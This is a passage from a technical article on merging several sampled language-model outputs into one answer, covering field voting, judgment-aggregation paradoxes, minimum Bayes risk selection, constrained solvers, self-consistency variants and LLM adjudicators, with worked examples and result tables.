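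When the samples do describe the same material, voting on each field separately can help a lot. If a model gets each of three fields right 80% of the time, independently, a single sample gets the whole record right 51% of the time. With three samples, at least two are right about a given field 90% of the time, so the whole merged record is right about 72% of the time.

Many papers describe several materials, though, so a program must work out which records correspond before it votes on their fields. It can treat the identifying fields as a unit. If records must share both matrix and filler to count as the same material, the three samples stay separate and the false record doesn't appear. A program can also flag any merged record that appears in none of the samples, then look for a passage in the paper that supports all its fields together.

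### Three chains that merge into a loop

Suppose a model has to extract the order of three steps in a laboratory procedure as a graph, with an arrow from each step to the next. Three samples give three different orders.

| Link | Sample 1: A→B→C | Sample 2: B→C→A | Sample 3: C→A→B | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| B→C | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| C→A | no | yes | yes | 2 |

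Every sample gives an order that someone could follow, but a majority vote keeps all three links, which form a loop with no first step. If the model produces the three orders equally often, drawing more samples will not reliably fix this.

A higher threshold can keep loops out of the merged output if no sample contains one. A loop of $k$ links cannot survive if each link must appear in more than $(k-1)/k$ of the samples. Each link would then be missing from less than $1/k$ of them, so at least one sample would have to contain the whole loop. The threshold must be above two thirds for three links and above 90% for ten. Raising it this far greatly reduces recall. In the example, it removes every link and leaves no order.

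### The discursive dilemma

Courts have the same problem. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three judges who must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. The first judge thinks the contract was valid but sees no breach. The second sees a breach but thinks the contract was invalid. The third accepts both points and is the only one to find the defendant liable. If the court votes on each question separately, it decides, each time by two to one, that the contract was valid, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

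An invoice can go wrong in the same way. Suppose three samples give the subtotal, tax and total as (100, 20, 120), (100, 10, 110) and (90, 20, 110). Each sample adds up, but voting by field gives a subtotal of 100, tax of 20 and a total of 110, when the total should be 120.

List and Pettit proved that a cleverer way of counting votes on each statement cannot remove the problem. Their theorem concerns two or more voters who judge a set of connected statements, including at least P, Q, "P and Q" and the denial of "P and Q". Each voter accepts either a statement or its denial, never both, and accepts whatever follows from the statements they have accepted. No procedure can guarantee that the group's judgments also have these properties while meeting three conditions:

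- It works for every possible combination of such voters.
- It gives every voter the same weight.
- It decides each statement only from the votes on that statement, using the same rule for all of them.

The theorem therefore rules out simple majorities, two-thirds majorities and unanimity as general solutions. A strict threshold may avoid contradictions, but it can leave questions undecided or leave out a statement that follows from the accepted ones.

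The theorem does not imply that contradictions are common. If more than half the samples are identical, a majority vote on each part returns their shared answer. Contradictions can arise only when no complete answer has a majority, which is more likely for large structures.

*The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009), a later review, shows that majority voting can produce a contradiction when three or more statements cannot all be true together, although any smaller selection of them could be. The three links of the loop fit this description, as do the three amounts on the invoice. The polystyrene record does not, because no rule of logic prevents polystyrene from containing 5% silica. A program can detect the loop and the bad sum by itself, but detecting a false combination of materials requires the source paper.

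List thinks the most promising approach is to stop deciding each statement separately. The simplest way to do this is to vote on some fields and calculate the rest. For the invoice, a program could vote on the subtotal and tax, then add them to get a total of 120. But if it voted on the tax and total instead, it would get a subtotal of 90, so someone has to decide which fields the model reads most reliably. In human groups, such rules also give people a reason to misreport their views, which List considers their most serious drawback. This drawback does not apply to samples from a language model.

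### Selecting the sample closest to the others

A program can avoid mixing samples by returning one of them whole. Minimum Bayes risk selection chooses the sample with the smallest average distance from all the samples:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{y \in \{y_1, \ldots, y_n\}} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} d(y, y_j)$$

Here $d$ measures how much two answers differ. The average estimates how wrong an answer would be if the truth were distributed like the model's samples. If $d$ is 0 for identical answers and 1 for all others, the formula gives the plurality vote, as *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) and *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) point out.

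For records, the distance can be the number of fields that differ. The original three records then tie, because any two of them differ in two fields. Adding two more samples breaks the tie.

| | Matrix | Filler | Loading | Total distance from the five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | polystyrene | silica | 1% | 7 |
| Sample 2 | polystyrene | alumina | 5% | 8 |
| Sample 3 | epoxy | silica | 5% | 8 |
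| Sample 4 | polystyrene | zirconia | 1% | 9 |
| Sample 5 | nylon | silica | 5% | 8 |
| Vote on each field | polystyrene | silica | 5% | 6 |

Sample 1 has the smallest total distance of the samples, so it is selected. The record from the field vote has an even smaller total distance, so by this measure it is the better answer, even though the model never proposed that combination.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, argue for using merged outputs that no sample gave. Their method converts each sample into a label, set, graph or other structure, then looks for the structure with the lowest average distance to the samples, whether or not any sample contained it. They prove that when the distance counts differing items, the best set or graph consists of the items that appear in at least half of the samples. Across question answering,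 summarisation and translation, the merged answers consistently scored better than those from standard methods, including self-consistency.

The right choice of distance depends on how much a partly correct answer is worth. If three correct fields out of four are nearly as useful as four, it makes sense to count the differing fields. If one wrong field makes a record useless, the all-or-nothing distance is more appropriate, and the best answer is the most common complete record. The graph rule can also produce loops. Given the three orders of the laboratory steps, it would return all three links, which form a loop.

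Selecting a whole sample can't correct errors by combining samples, so if every sample contains a mistake, the result does too. The selected sample may also break a rule, so a program should discard invalid samples first. Comparing the samples takes no further calls to the model.

The most central sample can also be a poor compromise. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a customer whose router keeps losing its connection. The prompt tells the model to write either repair instructions or an email requesting a replacement. Of six candidate replies, two are instructions, three are emails and one mixes both formats. The standard method selects the mixed reply, which resembles both groups but breaks the instruction to choose one format.

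To measure the problem, Eikema and colleagues built 3,000 sets of candidate replies that differed in purpose, emotion or layout. They checked whether the method selected the same reply from the full set as it would have from only the replies of that type. It did in 36% of cases with one common similarity measure and 48% with another. These were conversational texts, but extraction could have a similar problem if a document has two plausible interpretations and one sample mixes them. Grouping the samples by interpretation before choosing among them would make this less likely.

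### Maximising votes within the rules

A program can combine parts of different samples without breaking the structure if it considers only outputs that obey the rules. Chen and colleagues did this for graphs generated from text, using ten samples at a temperature of 0.7:

1. Match the nodes and links that correspond across the samples, using the similarity of their labels and the shape of the graphs.
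2. Combine all the samples into one large graph and record the share of samples that contain each node and link.
3. Write the rules as logical constraints, such as "no loops" or "every item except the root has exactly one parent".
4. Use a solver, a program that searches for the best solution under given constraints, to decide which nodes and links to keep.

If $P(a)$ is the vote share of element $a$, and $x_a$ is 1 when the solver keeps the element and 0 when it drops it, the solver maximises

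$$\sum_a \left[ x_a \log P(a) + (1 - x_a) \log (1 - P(a)) \right]$$

among the graphs that obey the rules. In the loop example, each link has a vote share of 2/3. Keeping a link adds $\log(2/3)$, or −0.41, and dropping one adds $\log(1/3)$, or −1.10. Keeping all three would score −1.22, but the rule against loops forbids it. The best remaining choice is to keep any two, for a score of −1.91. The result is one of the three original orders, and the solver has no basis for choosing between them. The constraints guarantee a possible order, but the votes do not contain enough information to find the right one.

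Constraints can also keep elements that a majority vote would drop. Suppose a taxonomy (a tree of categories) needs a parent for "otter", and the samples give three different parents with vote shares of 40%, 30% and 30%. A majority vote drops all three and leaves "otter" without a parent. A solver that must give it exactly one parent will choose the one with 40%, unless that would break another constraint.

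The table gives the results for GPT-4o in percent. The taxonomies came from WordNet, a database of English words, and the flowcharts came from written procedures. GPT-4o generated the single answer at a temperature close to zero.

| Task and method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Graphs that obey every rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomies, one answer | 75.8 | 66.6 | 69.7 | 83.0 |
| Taxonomies, majority vote on links | 84.1 | 54.5 | 64.0 | 75.0 |
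| Taxonomies, votes with rules | 80.0 | 73.5 | 75.9 | 99.0 |
| Flowcharts, one answer | 81.0 | 78.7 | 79.1 | 96.6 |
| Flowcharts, majority vote on links | 82.9 | 75.6 | 78.2 | 71.5 |
| Flowcharts, votes with rules | 80.9 | 79.9 | 79.7 | 99.1 |

The majority vote damaged the structure of many graphs. Single answers were valid flowcharts 96.6% of the time, but merging ten answers link by link reduced this to 71.5%. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the valid share fell from 94.5% to 51.2%. Precision rose in both tasks, so a practitioner who checked only the share of wrong links would miss the damage.

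Adding the rules restored the structure and raised recall. Averaged over four models, F1 was 8.6 points higher than for a single answer on taxonomies, but only 0.8 points higher on flowcharts. The taxonomy rules specify how many parents each item must have, which probably makes them more useful for choosing links than the flowchart rules.

In a third task, the model turned questions about a scene of coloured shapes into small programs whose output was the answer. GPT-4o answered 65.3% of questions correctly with one program and 51.7% with a majority vote on the programs' links. Discarding programs that failed and voting on the answers from the rest raised accuracy to 80.3%, and combining the programs under the rules raised it to 81.3%. When software can run or otherwise test each sample, filtering may provide most of the benefit without a solver.

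The constrained merge requires correctly matched nodes and rules written in a form the solver accepts. If no combination of the sampled elements obeys the rules, the solver returns nothing, which can serve as an abstention. Quality levelled off at five to eight samples. With Llama 3.1 8B, it then declined slightly on taxonomies and programs, possibly because the model repeated the same mistakes, which gave those mistakes more votes.

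### Rules that connect separate decisions

The same approach works when a model answers many small questions whose answers must be consistent with one another. Pauk and Pacheco (2026), in *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction*, tested it on coreference resolution, the task of deciding which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. The model compares two expressions at a time, and its answers must be transitive so that the expressions fall into separate groups.

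Suppose ten samples are drawn for each pair. Nine say that A and B match, eight say that B and C match, and three say that A and C match. Separate majority votes give yes, yes and no, which is impossible. A solver instead adds up the vote shares behind each possible set of answers:

| Answer | Sum of vote shares |
|---|---|
| All three are the same person | 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 2.0 |
| Only A and B are the same | 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.8 |
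| Only B and C are the same | 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.6 |
| Only A and C are the same | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6 |
| All three are different | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.0 |

The solver chooses the first answer, although seven of ten samples marked A and C as different. To keep the output consistent, it has to reject at least one vote, and it may reject a correct one.

Pauk and Pacheco express the transitivity rule as $d_{AB} + d_{BC} - 1 \le d_{AC}$, where each $d$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the first two are 1, the third must also be 1. Integer linear programming, a standard method, can find the best valid answer under rules in this form.

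Their other task used tweets by members of the US Congress. The model had to identify the moral theme of a tweet, such as care or fairness, and the role of each person or thing mentioned, such as providing care or causing harm. Roles had to fit the theme, and no two people or things could have the same role. The table gives F1 in percent, averaged over the classes, with ten samples per decision.

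| Task and model | Votes alone | Votes with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Moral theme, Llama 3.1 8B | 41.9 | 44.7 |
| Moral theme, GPT-5 | 56.3 | 56.7 |
| Roles, Llama 3.1 8B | 27.6 | 31.7 |
| Roles, GPT-5 | 45.6 | 47.3 |
| Coreference in general texts, Llama 3.1 8B | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| Coreference in biomedical texts, Mistral 7B | 74.7 | 78.1 |

The rules removed every contradiction, including 817 in GPT-5's answers about tweets and 15,086 in the general coreference texts. F1 improved much less, by 0.4 to 4.1 points. Making an answer consistent often means replacing one wrong answer with another, or changing a right answer to fit a wrong one.

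The rules can make results worse when the scores are poor. One alternative to sampling scored each possible answer by how likely the model was to write the text if that answer were true. On the general coreference texts, its F1 was 39.7% without the transitivity rule and 37.1% with it. Under that rule, a false match between two groups of mentions can force a program to merge the groups completely.

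For the strongest model, GPT-5, a single prompt also did better than the merge. When Pauk and Pacheco put the rules in the prompt and asked for the theme and all the roles at once, GPT-5 scored 57.7% on themes and 53.5% on roles, compared with 56.7% and 47.3% for constrained voting over separate answers. These results are a reason to try asking for the complete structure before dividing it into separate questions. The solver added little time. It took 0.11 seconds per tweet and about 3 seconds per biomedical document, while sampling took 12 seconds per tweet and two minutes per document.

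### Merging ranked lists

Rankings can also produce loops. If three samples rank films as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three put A before B, two put B before C and two put C before A. This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. A program can avoid the loop by giving each film a score based on its positions and sorting by score, since numerical scores can't form a loop. In this example, all three films tie.

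However, such scores can go against the majority. Suppose a film gets 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and so on down to 1/10 for tenth. If three lists put A first and B second, while two put B first and A tenth, A gets 3.2 points and B gets 3.5. B wins, although three of the five lists rank A higher.

*Beyond Sampling* (Do, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a method of this kind called Self-Sorting. In one experiment, GPT-4o chose and ranked ten films for a user from 100 candidates in MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. The correct choices were the last ten films the user had rated, and the other 90 candidates were unrelated films chosen at random.

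The measure was nDCG@10, which rewards a list for including correct items and placing them near the top. A correct item in position $p$ earns $1/\log_2(p+1)$, so first place is worth 1, third place 0.5 and tenth place 0.29. The program adds up the credit for the first ten positions and divides by the highest possible total, so a perfect list scores 100%.

Self-Sorting first has the model write eight lists. The model then ranks those lists from best to worst, eight separate times. In each of these rankings, a film in position $p$ of the list ranked $r$ receives

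$$\left(\frac{1}{r}\right)^{\lambda} \left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{1-\lambda}$$

points. The setting $\lambda$ controls how much the rank of the list matters compared with the film's position in it. For MovieLens, Do and colleagues chose 0.9 using separate validation data. A film in second place on the best list then gets 0.93 points, while a film in first place on the second-best list gets only 0.54. The program adds up the points and returns the ten films with the highest totals.

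| Method | nDCG@10 (%) |
|---|---|
| One of the eight lists, chosen at random | 37.01 |
| List chosen by the model | 38.88 |
| List that overlaps most with the others | 40.26 |
| Self-Sorting | 42.25 |
| Best single list, chosen using the correct answers | 52.80 |
| Best combination of films from all eight lists, chosen using the correct answers | 77.83 |

The last two rows are upper limits, because no real system has the correct answers. They show that the eight lists together contained far more correct films than any one list did, so returning a single list misses many of them. But those films are hard to identify. Choosing the list that overlapped most with the others closed about a fifth of the gap between a random list and the best one, and Self-Sorting closed a third. Measured against the best possible combination, Self-Sorting achieved only 13% of the available improvement.

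For one user, the merged list included seven of the ten correct films, while the most overlapping list and the list the model chose each included five. On other data, the merged list's advantage over the most overlapping list was often smaller. With GPT-4o and 100 candidates, it was 0.3 points on one set of missing database facts, 0.7 on another and 0.9 on web search results. It was 3.9 points when the model had to search 1,000 passages.

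Much of the improvement came from having the model judge the lists. When Do and colleagues left out those judgements and merged the MovieLens lists by film position alone, the score was 40.6%, almost the same as for the most overlapping list. Using the judgements to select one whole list gave 40.1%, so merging and judging worked better together than separately. The judgements increased the number of model calls from eight to sixteen and, with Llama 3.3 70B, the running time on MovieLens from 7 hours to more than 16.

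## Using a language model to merge the answers

For long records or free text, the rule for matching answers can be harder to write than the original prompt. The alternative is an adjudicator, a language model call that takes the samples and returns a final answer. It can recognise "SiO2" and "silica" as the same filler without a synonym table, but it can also misread or miscount the samples, or invent content.

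### Universal Self-Consistency

Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) proposed a simple version in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*. The program numbers the sampled responses, puts them all in one prompt and asks the model that wrote them to select the most consistent one "based on majority consensus". The model replies with a number, and the program returns the response with that number unchanged.

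In one example, the question required a list of entities, and no two responses gave the same list. The model picked the response whose entities appeared most often in the others. A program could do the same by counting, but it would need a rule for matching the entities.

The table gives results in percent for eight samples. The mathematics and TruthfulQA results are for PaLM 2-L, a Google model, and the code results are for GPT-3.5. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. For code, the plain vote counts the results of running each program. The last column is an upper limit because it uses the correct answers to pick the best sample.

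| Task | Greedy answer | Random sample | Plain vote | Universal Self-Consistency | Best of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.7 | 82.9 | 90.4 | 90.2 | 96.2 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 28.0 | 37.9 | 37.4 | 57.2 |
| Database queries (BIRD-SQL) | 42.4 | 41.9 | 45.6 | 45.5 | 53.3 |
| Open questions (TruthfulQA) | 62.1 | 62.9 | not possible | 67.7 | 93.8 |

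The adjudicator did about as well as vote counting, but no better, on tasks where a program could count the votes. On database queries, it had the advantage of comparing the queries by reading them, without running them. It was most useful on TruthfulQA, where a plain vote was impossible, although it still fell far short of the best available sample.

### Prompt length, order and missing votes

The prompt gets longer with every sample. When Chen and colleagues went from eight samples to 16, accuracy on GSM8K fell, and the adjudicator's choices matched the plain vote less often. They suggest that the model had trouble with long prompts and counted imperfectly. Later models accept much longer prompts, but keeping the prompt short still makes sense. For structured outputs, a program can show the adjudicator only the final records, without the reasoning.

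Chen and colleagues also shuffled the responses into five random orders. Accuracy varied by only a few tenths of a point, and they concluded that order had little effect. But this test would miss a tendency to choose the first response. The samples are independent draws from one prompt, so the first is as likely to be right as any other, and an adjudicator that always chose it would have about the same accuracy in every order. PaLM 2-L did much better than a random sample, so it can't always have chosen the first response, but it may sometimes have done so.

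A more direct test is to record the position of each chosen response. With eight samples in random order, the first should be chosen about one time in eight if position has no effect. *Integrative Decoding* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method tended to choose the first response in the prompt when tested on six models with seven to nine billion parameters.

The method also loses the vote share, which is the fraction of samples that agree with the chosen one. If the adjudicator replies "3", the reply doesn't show whether seven of the eight samples agreed with sample 3 or only two. Running the adjudicator again on a shuffled list measures how stable its choice is, but not how much the samples agree. A program could count the samples that match the chosen one, but it would need the matching rule that the method was meant to avoid.

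### Latent Self-Consistency: comparing summary tokens

*Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2026) replaces the adjudicator's prompt with a numerical comparison. The method adds six special "summary tokens" to the end of each sampled answer and runs the model on them, reusing the computation from generating the answer. Averaging the model's internal values for the six tokens gives an embedding of the whole answer.

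The program then computes the cosine similarity $S_{ij}$ between every pair of answers. In the basic version, answer $i$ gets the score

$$w_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i} e^{S_{ij}/0.5}$$

where $N$ is the number of samples. The highest score wins.

The exponential makes close matches count for much more than partial ones. A similarity of 1 contributes 7.39 to the sum, 0.5 contributes 2.72 and 0 contributes 1. Suppose one answer matches two others perfectly and has a similarity of 0 to two more, while a vague answer has a similarity of 0.5 to all four. Both have an average similarity of 0.5, but the first has a sum of 16.8 and the second 10.9. The formula therefore helps avoid compromise answers, such as the mixed-format reply about the faulty router.

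Training adjusts the summary tokens so that they produce similar embeddings for answers with the same conclusion and different embeddings for answers with different conclusions. It leaves the language model unchanged, but the method requires access to the model's internal values, which many commercial services do not provide.

The table compares the methods' results, in percent, with ten samples per question. The short-answer figures are averages over six sets of questions on mathematics, facts and common sense. The long-answer figures combine different kinds of scores for open questions, code and summaries.

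| Model | Short: one sample | Short: plain vote | Short: Universal | Short: Latent | Long: Universal | Long: Latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3 | 72.2 | 67.7 | 72.3 | 64.8 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0 | 77.1 | 75.4 | 76.8 | 74.7 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4 | 82.7 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 76.8 | 77.6 |

Latent Self-Consistency was about as accurate as a plain vote on short answers, and 0.2 to 0.8 points more accurate than Universal Self-Consistency on long ones. A simple method based on word overlap scored 75.4% on Qwen3-8B's long answers, slightly better than both. Universal Self-Consistency scored 4.5 points below the plain vote with the small Llama model but only 0.2 below with the large one, so a weak adjudicator may account for much of the gap.

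Oh and Lee also checked how often each method chose an answer from the largest group of agreeing samples. Averaged over seven datasets, Universal Self-Consistency did so 79% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. Choosing a sample at random did so 75% to 86% of the time, only two to four points less. Latent Self-Consistency did so 93% to 97% of the time. For long answers, GPT-4.1 identified the largest group, so those figures depend on another model's judgement.

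A language model that merges answers can be accurate even if it often fails to pick the majority answer. Oh and Lee suggest that Universal Self-Consistency improves accuracy partly because the model tends to pick answers it rates as correct, even though it is prompted to pick the most common one. If so, it would be wrong to report the result as a vote.

Latent Self-Consistency also provides a confidence score. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.052 on trivia questions and 0.140 on competition mathematics, compared with 0.044 and 0.076 for ordinary vote shares. On open questions and code, where vote shares were not available, the error was 0.217 and 0.170, so a threshold based on the confidence score would need careful checking. The method added less than 1% to the running time, compared with 7% to 18% for Universal Self-Consistency.

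People who can only see the model's text can instead use an encoder trained in the same way. With Llama 3.1 8B, an untrained encoder reached 43.9% on competition mathematics, the trained encoder 50.4% and the summary tokens 52.6%. On trivia questions, the trained encoder reached 74.4% and the summary tokens 74.1%. None of these tests involved extracted records, in which a single wrong digit may barely change the embedding.

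### Merging during generation

Integrative Decoding merges the samples while the model writes a new answer. For each of $k$ sampled responses, the program builds a prompt that contains the question, that response and a request to answer the question again. The model processes all $k$ prompts in parallel. At each step, the program adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the prompts give to each possible next token and picks the token with the highest total:

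$$\hat{y}_t = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p(y \mid \text{prompt}_j, \hat{y}_{<t})$$

Here $\hat{y}_{<t}$ is the text written so far. The program adds the chosen token to every prompt and repeats the process, so all the prompts produce the same answer.

One prompt can effectively rule out a token by giving it a very low probability, even if most prompts favour it. Suppose three prompts give "silica" probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.02, and "alumina" probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. Silica would win a majority vote, but alumina is chosen because its log probabilities add up to −3.32, against −4.63 for silica.

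Cheng and colleagues tested the method on questions that the model had to answer from memory. In one test it listed five achievements of a computer scientist, and in another, LongFact, it wrote a long description of a subject. GPT-4 graded the facts. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B in percent.

| Method | Achievements that were correct | LongFact precision | LongFact recall |
|---|---|---|---|
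| Greedy answer | 26.6 | 90.0 | 70.7 |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 27.9 | 89.7 | 71.8 |
| Model reads the samples and rewrites the answer | 34.0 | 89.4 | 46.1 |
| Integrative Decoding | 42.0 | 92.2 | 77.7 |

Integrative Decoding was the only method in the table that improved both precision and recall on LongFact. The gain in correct achievements was the largest for any of the six models in the main tests, but for Llama 2 it was only 1.1 points. With four samples, Integrative Decoding took 11 times as long per token as greedy decoding, compared with nine times for Universal Self-Consistency and 19 times for rewriting. Integrative Decoding also needs the model's token probabilities.

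An earlier method, from Malon and Zhu's *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (2024), merges one sentence at a time. A model writes five candidates for the next sentence of a news summary, a program keeps the candidate whose words appear most often in the other four, and the model continues from there. Human raters judged 4.6% of the resulting sentences unsupported on one set of articles, compared with 8.5% for beam search, a standard method that develops several partial texts at once. On a second set, the rates were 6.1% and 7.7%.

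Choosing each sentence before writing the next was important. When Malon and Zhu took sentences from five complete, separately written summaries, 12.1% of the sentences were unsupported on the first set of articles. Voting on each field of a record separately has a similar problem. Choosing a record's polymer and filler before generating the loading might reduce it, but neither study tested this.

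### OneNet: two prompts and an adjudicator

In entity linking, an adjudicator often has to choose between only two database entries. *OneNet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system. A language model first summarises the candidates' descriptions and drops the candidates that seem unrelated to the mention. On six datasets, this left two to five candidates on average and kept the right entry for 76.5% to 88.5% of mentions.

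The model then answers two prompts:

- The context prompt includes the mention, the surrounding text, the candidates and a worked example, and asks the model to explain its choice.
- The prior prompt includes the mention and the candidates but leaves out the text. It asks which entity people most likely mean when they use that name.

If the two answers agree, the system accepts the entry. If they differ, an adjudicator reads the text and either chooses one of the two proposed entries or answers "none".

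These are two different prompts, so agreement means that the text and the model's general knowledge support the same entry. Agreement among repeated samples of one prompt means only that the prompt gives stable answers. The two prompts are not fully independent, though, because they use the same model and the same candidates, which the model chose after reading the text.

Two of the paper's examples show why both prompts can be useful. In one, the mention was "Sago" in an article about mine safety. The prior prompt returned the town of Sago, West Virginia, while the context prompt returned the Sago Mine disaster. The adjudicator correctly chose the disaster because the article discussed it in detail.

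The other article gave travel advice and recommended flying into John Wayne Airport in Orange County. The mention was "Orange County", but the context prompt returned the airport, apparently because the text was about air travel. The prior prompt returned Orange County, California, and the adjudicator selected that answer, with the explanation that the airport is in the county but is not the same thing.

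The merged answers had a higher F1 than either prompt alone on all six datasets. The context prompt did about two points better than the prior prompt on AIDA, a set of news articles, and about two points worse on AQUAINT. With Zephyr, a model with seven billion parameters, OneNet's F1 ranged from 65.0% to 79.6%, compared with 32.2% to 63.7% for Zephyr with one ordinary prompt. The shorter candidate list accounts for part of that difference. Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with two or three samples of the context prompt, so it isn't clear how much more the prior prompt adds than another sample of the context prompt would.

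The adjudicator's input was short because it contained only two entries. It averaged between 65 and 268 tokens on these datasets, compared with more than 1,600 for the context prompt.

OneNet did worse on ZESHEL, where Haffoudhi and colleagues list it at 51.08% and LELA at 83.11%. The two systems used different language models, so the gap does not measure the effect of merging. Liu and colleagues attribute OneNet's weaker results mainly to ZESHEL's long texts, which contain a lot of irrelevant information.

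### An example with 100 mentions

To illustrate how much an adjudicator can contribute in a system like OneNet, suppose the two prompts each process 100 mentions, and the adjudicator is right in 75% of the cases where one of them has the correct entry.

| Answers from the two prompts | Mentions | What the system does | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | Accepts the shared answer | 55 |
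| Only one right | 20 | Asks the adjudicator | 15 |
| Both wrong, same entry | 10 | Accepts the shared answer | 0 |
| Both wrong, different entries | 15 | Asks the adjudicator | 0 |

The system is right on 70 mentions. A perfect adjudicator would raise this only to 75, because neither prompt finds the right entry for the other 25. For ten of those, both prompts give the same wrong entry, so the system accepts it without calling the adjudicator.

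Whether 70% is an improvement depends on how accurate each prompt is alone. If each is right in ten of the 20 split cases, each is 65% accurate alone and the adjudicator adds five points. If the context prompt is right in 15 of them, it already reaches 70% and the adjudicator adds nothing. A practitioner should compare the adjudicator with the better of the two prompts.

If every mention has a correct entry, letting the adjudicator answer "none" cannot raise accuracy above 75%, but it can prevent wrong links. If the adjudicator rejected both entries in all 15 cases where they were wrong and different from each other, the number of wrong links would fall from 30 to 15.

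Kankariya and Arık (2026) report real figures of this kind in *PoTRE*. They had Gemini 3 Flash answer questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test, using four procedures, such as debating the answer or planning it in stages. An adjudicator then chose among the four answers. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| Different answers among the four | Questions | At least one candidate right (%) | Adjudicator right (%) | Share of recoverable answers chosen (%) |
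|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,217 | 52.6 | 52.4 | nearly 100 |
| 2 | 718 | 52.6 | 35.9 | 68 |
| 3 | 321 | 38.6 | 23.4 | 61 |
| 4 | 208 | 20.7 | 5.8 | 28 |

When all four candidates differed, the adjudicator picked the right one only slightly more often than the 25% expected by chance. Nearly half of the answers on which all four agreed were wrong, and the adjudicator had no alternative to choose in those cases.

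### Overruling the majority

An adjudicator can reject a popular wrong answer, which a plain vote cannot. Kankariya and Arık found that, when a right answer had lost to a more common wrong one, the adjudicator recovered the right answer in 41% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33% with Gemini 3 Flash, 30% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 22% with DeepSeek V3.2. The rate also depended on the prompt. Gemini 3 Flash recovered 33.5% of these answers when asked for step-by-step reasoning and 25.3% when given a neutral request.

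Kankariya and Arık describe the result as a net accuracy gain of more than two points for each model, but they count the recovered answers without subtracting the correct majorities that the adjudicator overruled. Suppose the vote is right on 80 of 100 inputs, and a minority answer is right on ten of the others. An adjudicator that recovers 30% of those ten answers gains three inputs. If it also overrules 4% of the 80 correct majorities, it loses 3.2 and does slightly worse than the vote.

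In Oh and Lee's test on GSM8K, a plain vote with Llama 3.1 8B was right on 92.2% of questions and Universal Self-Consistency on 86.2%. If both methods used the same samples, the model choosing the final answer must have replaced the vote's right answer with a wrong one on at least 6% of questions.

In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a model judge with a majority vote in four systems where several copies of a small model work together. The judge's average accuracy was 0.4 to 1.1 points lower in three of the systems and 0.1 points higher in the fourth. Similarly, in Self-Sorting's tests on film rankings, counting overlap selected a better list than the model did.

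Adjudicators can also prefer the answer with more supporters even when its evidence is weaker, as Yang and colleagues warn. Their system finds the point where two chains of reasoning diverge and has a model compare the next few steps. They trained that model on cases where popularity did not reliably indicate the right answer. Average accuracy was 2.7 to 3.6 points higher than with a majority vote. For entity linking, a simple precaution is to show each proposed entry once, without its vote count, so that the adjudicator has to judge it against the text.

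### Preferring longer answers

An adjudicator may choose a longer answer because it looks more thorough. None of these experiments measured that bias separately, but one shows that asking for detail can affect the choice. When Chen and colleagues asked for the "most detailed" summary of a government report instead of the most consistent one, a measure of word overlap with a human summary rose from 40.2% to 42.4%. The same instruction could be harmful in extraction, where a record with three invented fields is more detailed than one that correctly leaves them blank. Comparing the average length of the chosen answers with that of all the samples would reveal a bias toward longer answers.

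### Writing a new answer

Some adjudicators write a new answer instead of selecting a sample. This can combine correct parts of several samples, but it can also leave out true facts. When Llama 3 rewrote its LongFact answers from the samples, recall fell from 70.7% to 46.1% without any gain in precision.

Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues found in *The Majority is not always right* (2025) that training can make rewriting more useful. They gave Qwen3-1.7B eight solutions to a competition problem, told it that any, all or none might be correct, and asked it to fix mistakes, fill gaps and write a final solution. The table gives accuracy in percent on four contests of 30 problems each.

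| Contest | Plain vote | Untrained model writes the answer | Trained model writes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 67.9 | 63.6 | 70.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 45.9 | 44.9 | 50.0 |
| HMMT 2024 | 29.0 | 29.5 | 33.3 |
| HMMT 2025 | 26.7 | 27.9 | 32.1 |

The untrained model did worse than the vote on two contests and slightly better on the other two. The trained model did better on all four. During training, it received a reward only when its final answer was correct.

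The training set had to include examples in which the majority answer was right as well as examples in which it was wrong. Training only on examples with a wrong majority gave 64.2% accuracy on AIME 2024, barely better than no training. Adding half as many examples with a right majority raised accuracy to 70.7%.

The trained model gained most over the vote when few solutions agreed, and did about as well as the vote when many did. This suggests accepting the winner when it has a large vote share and calling an adjudicator only for close votes, which also takes fewer calls. The vote-share threshold needs testing on labelled examples, since the contests had single answers that software could check.

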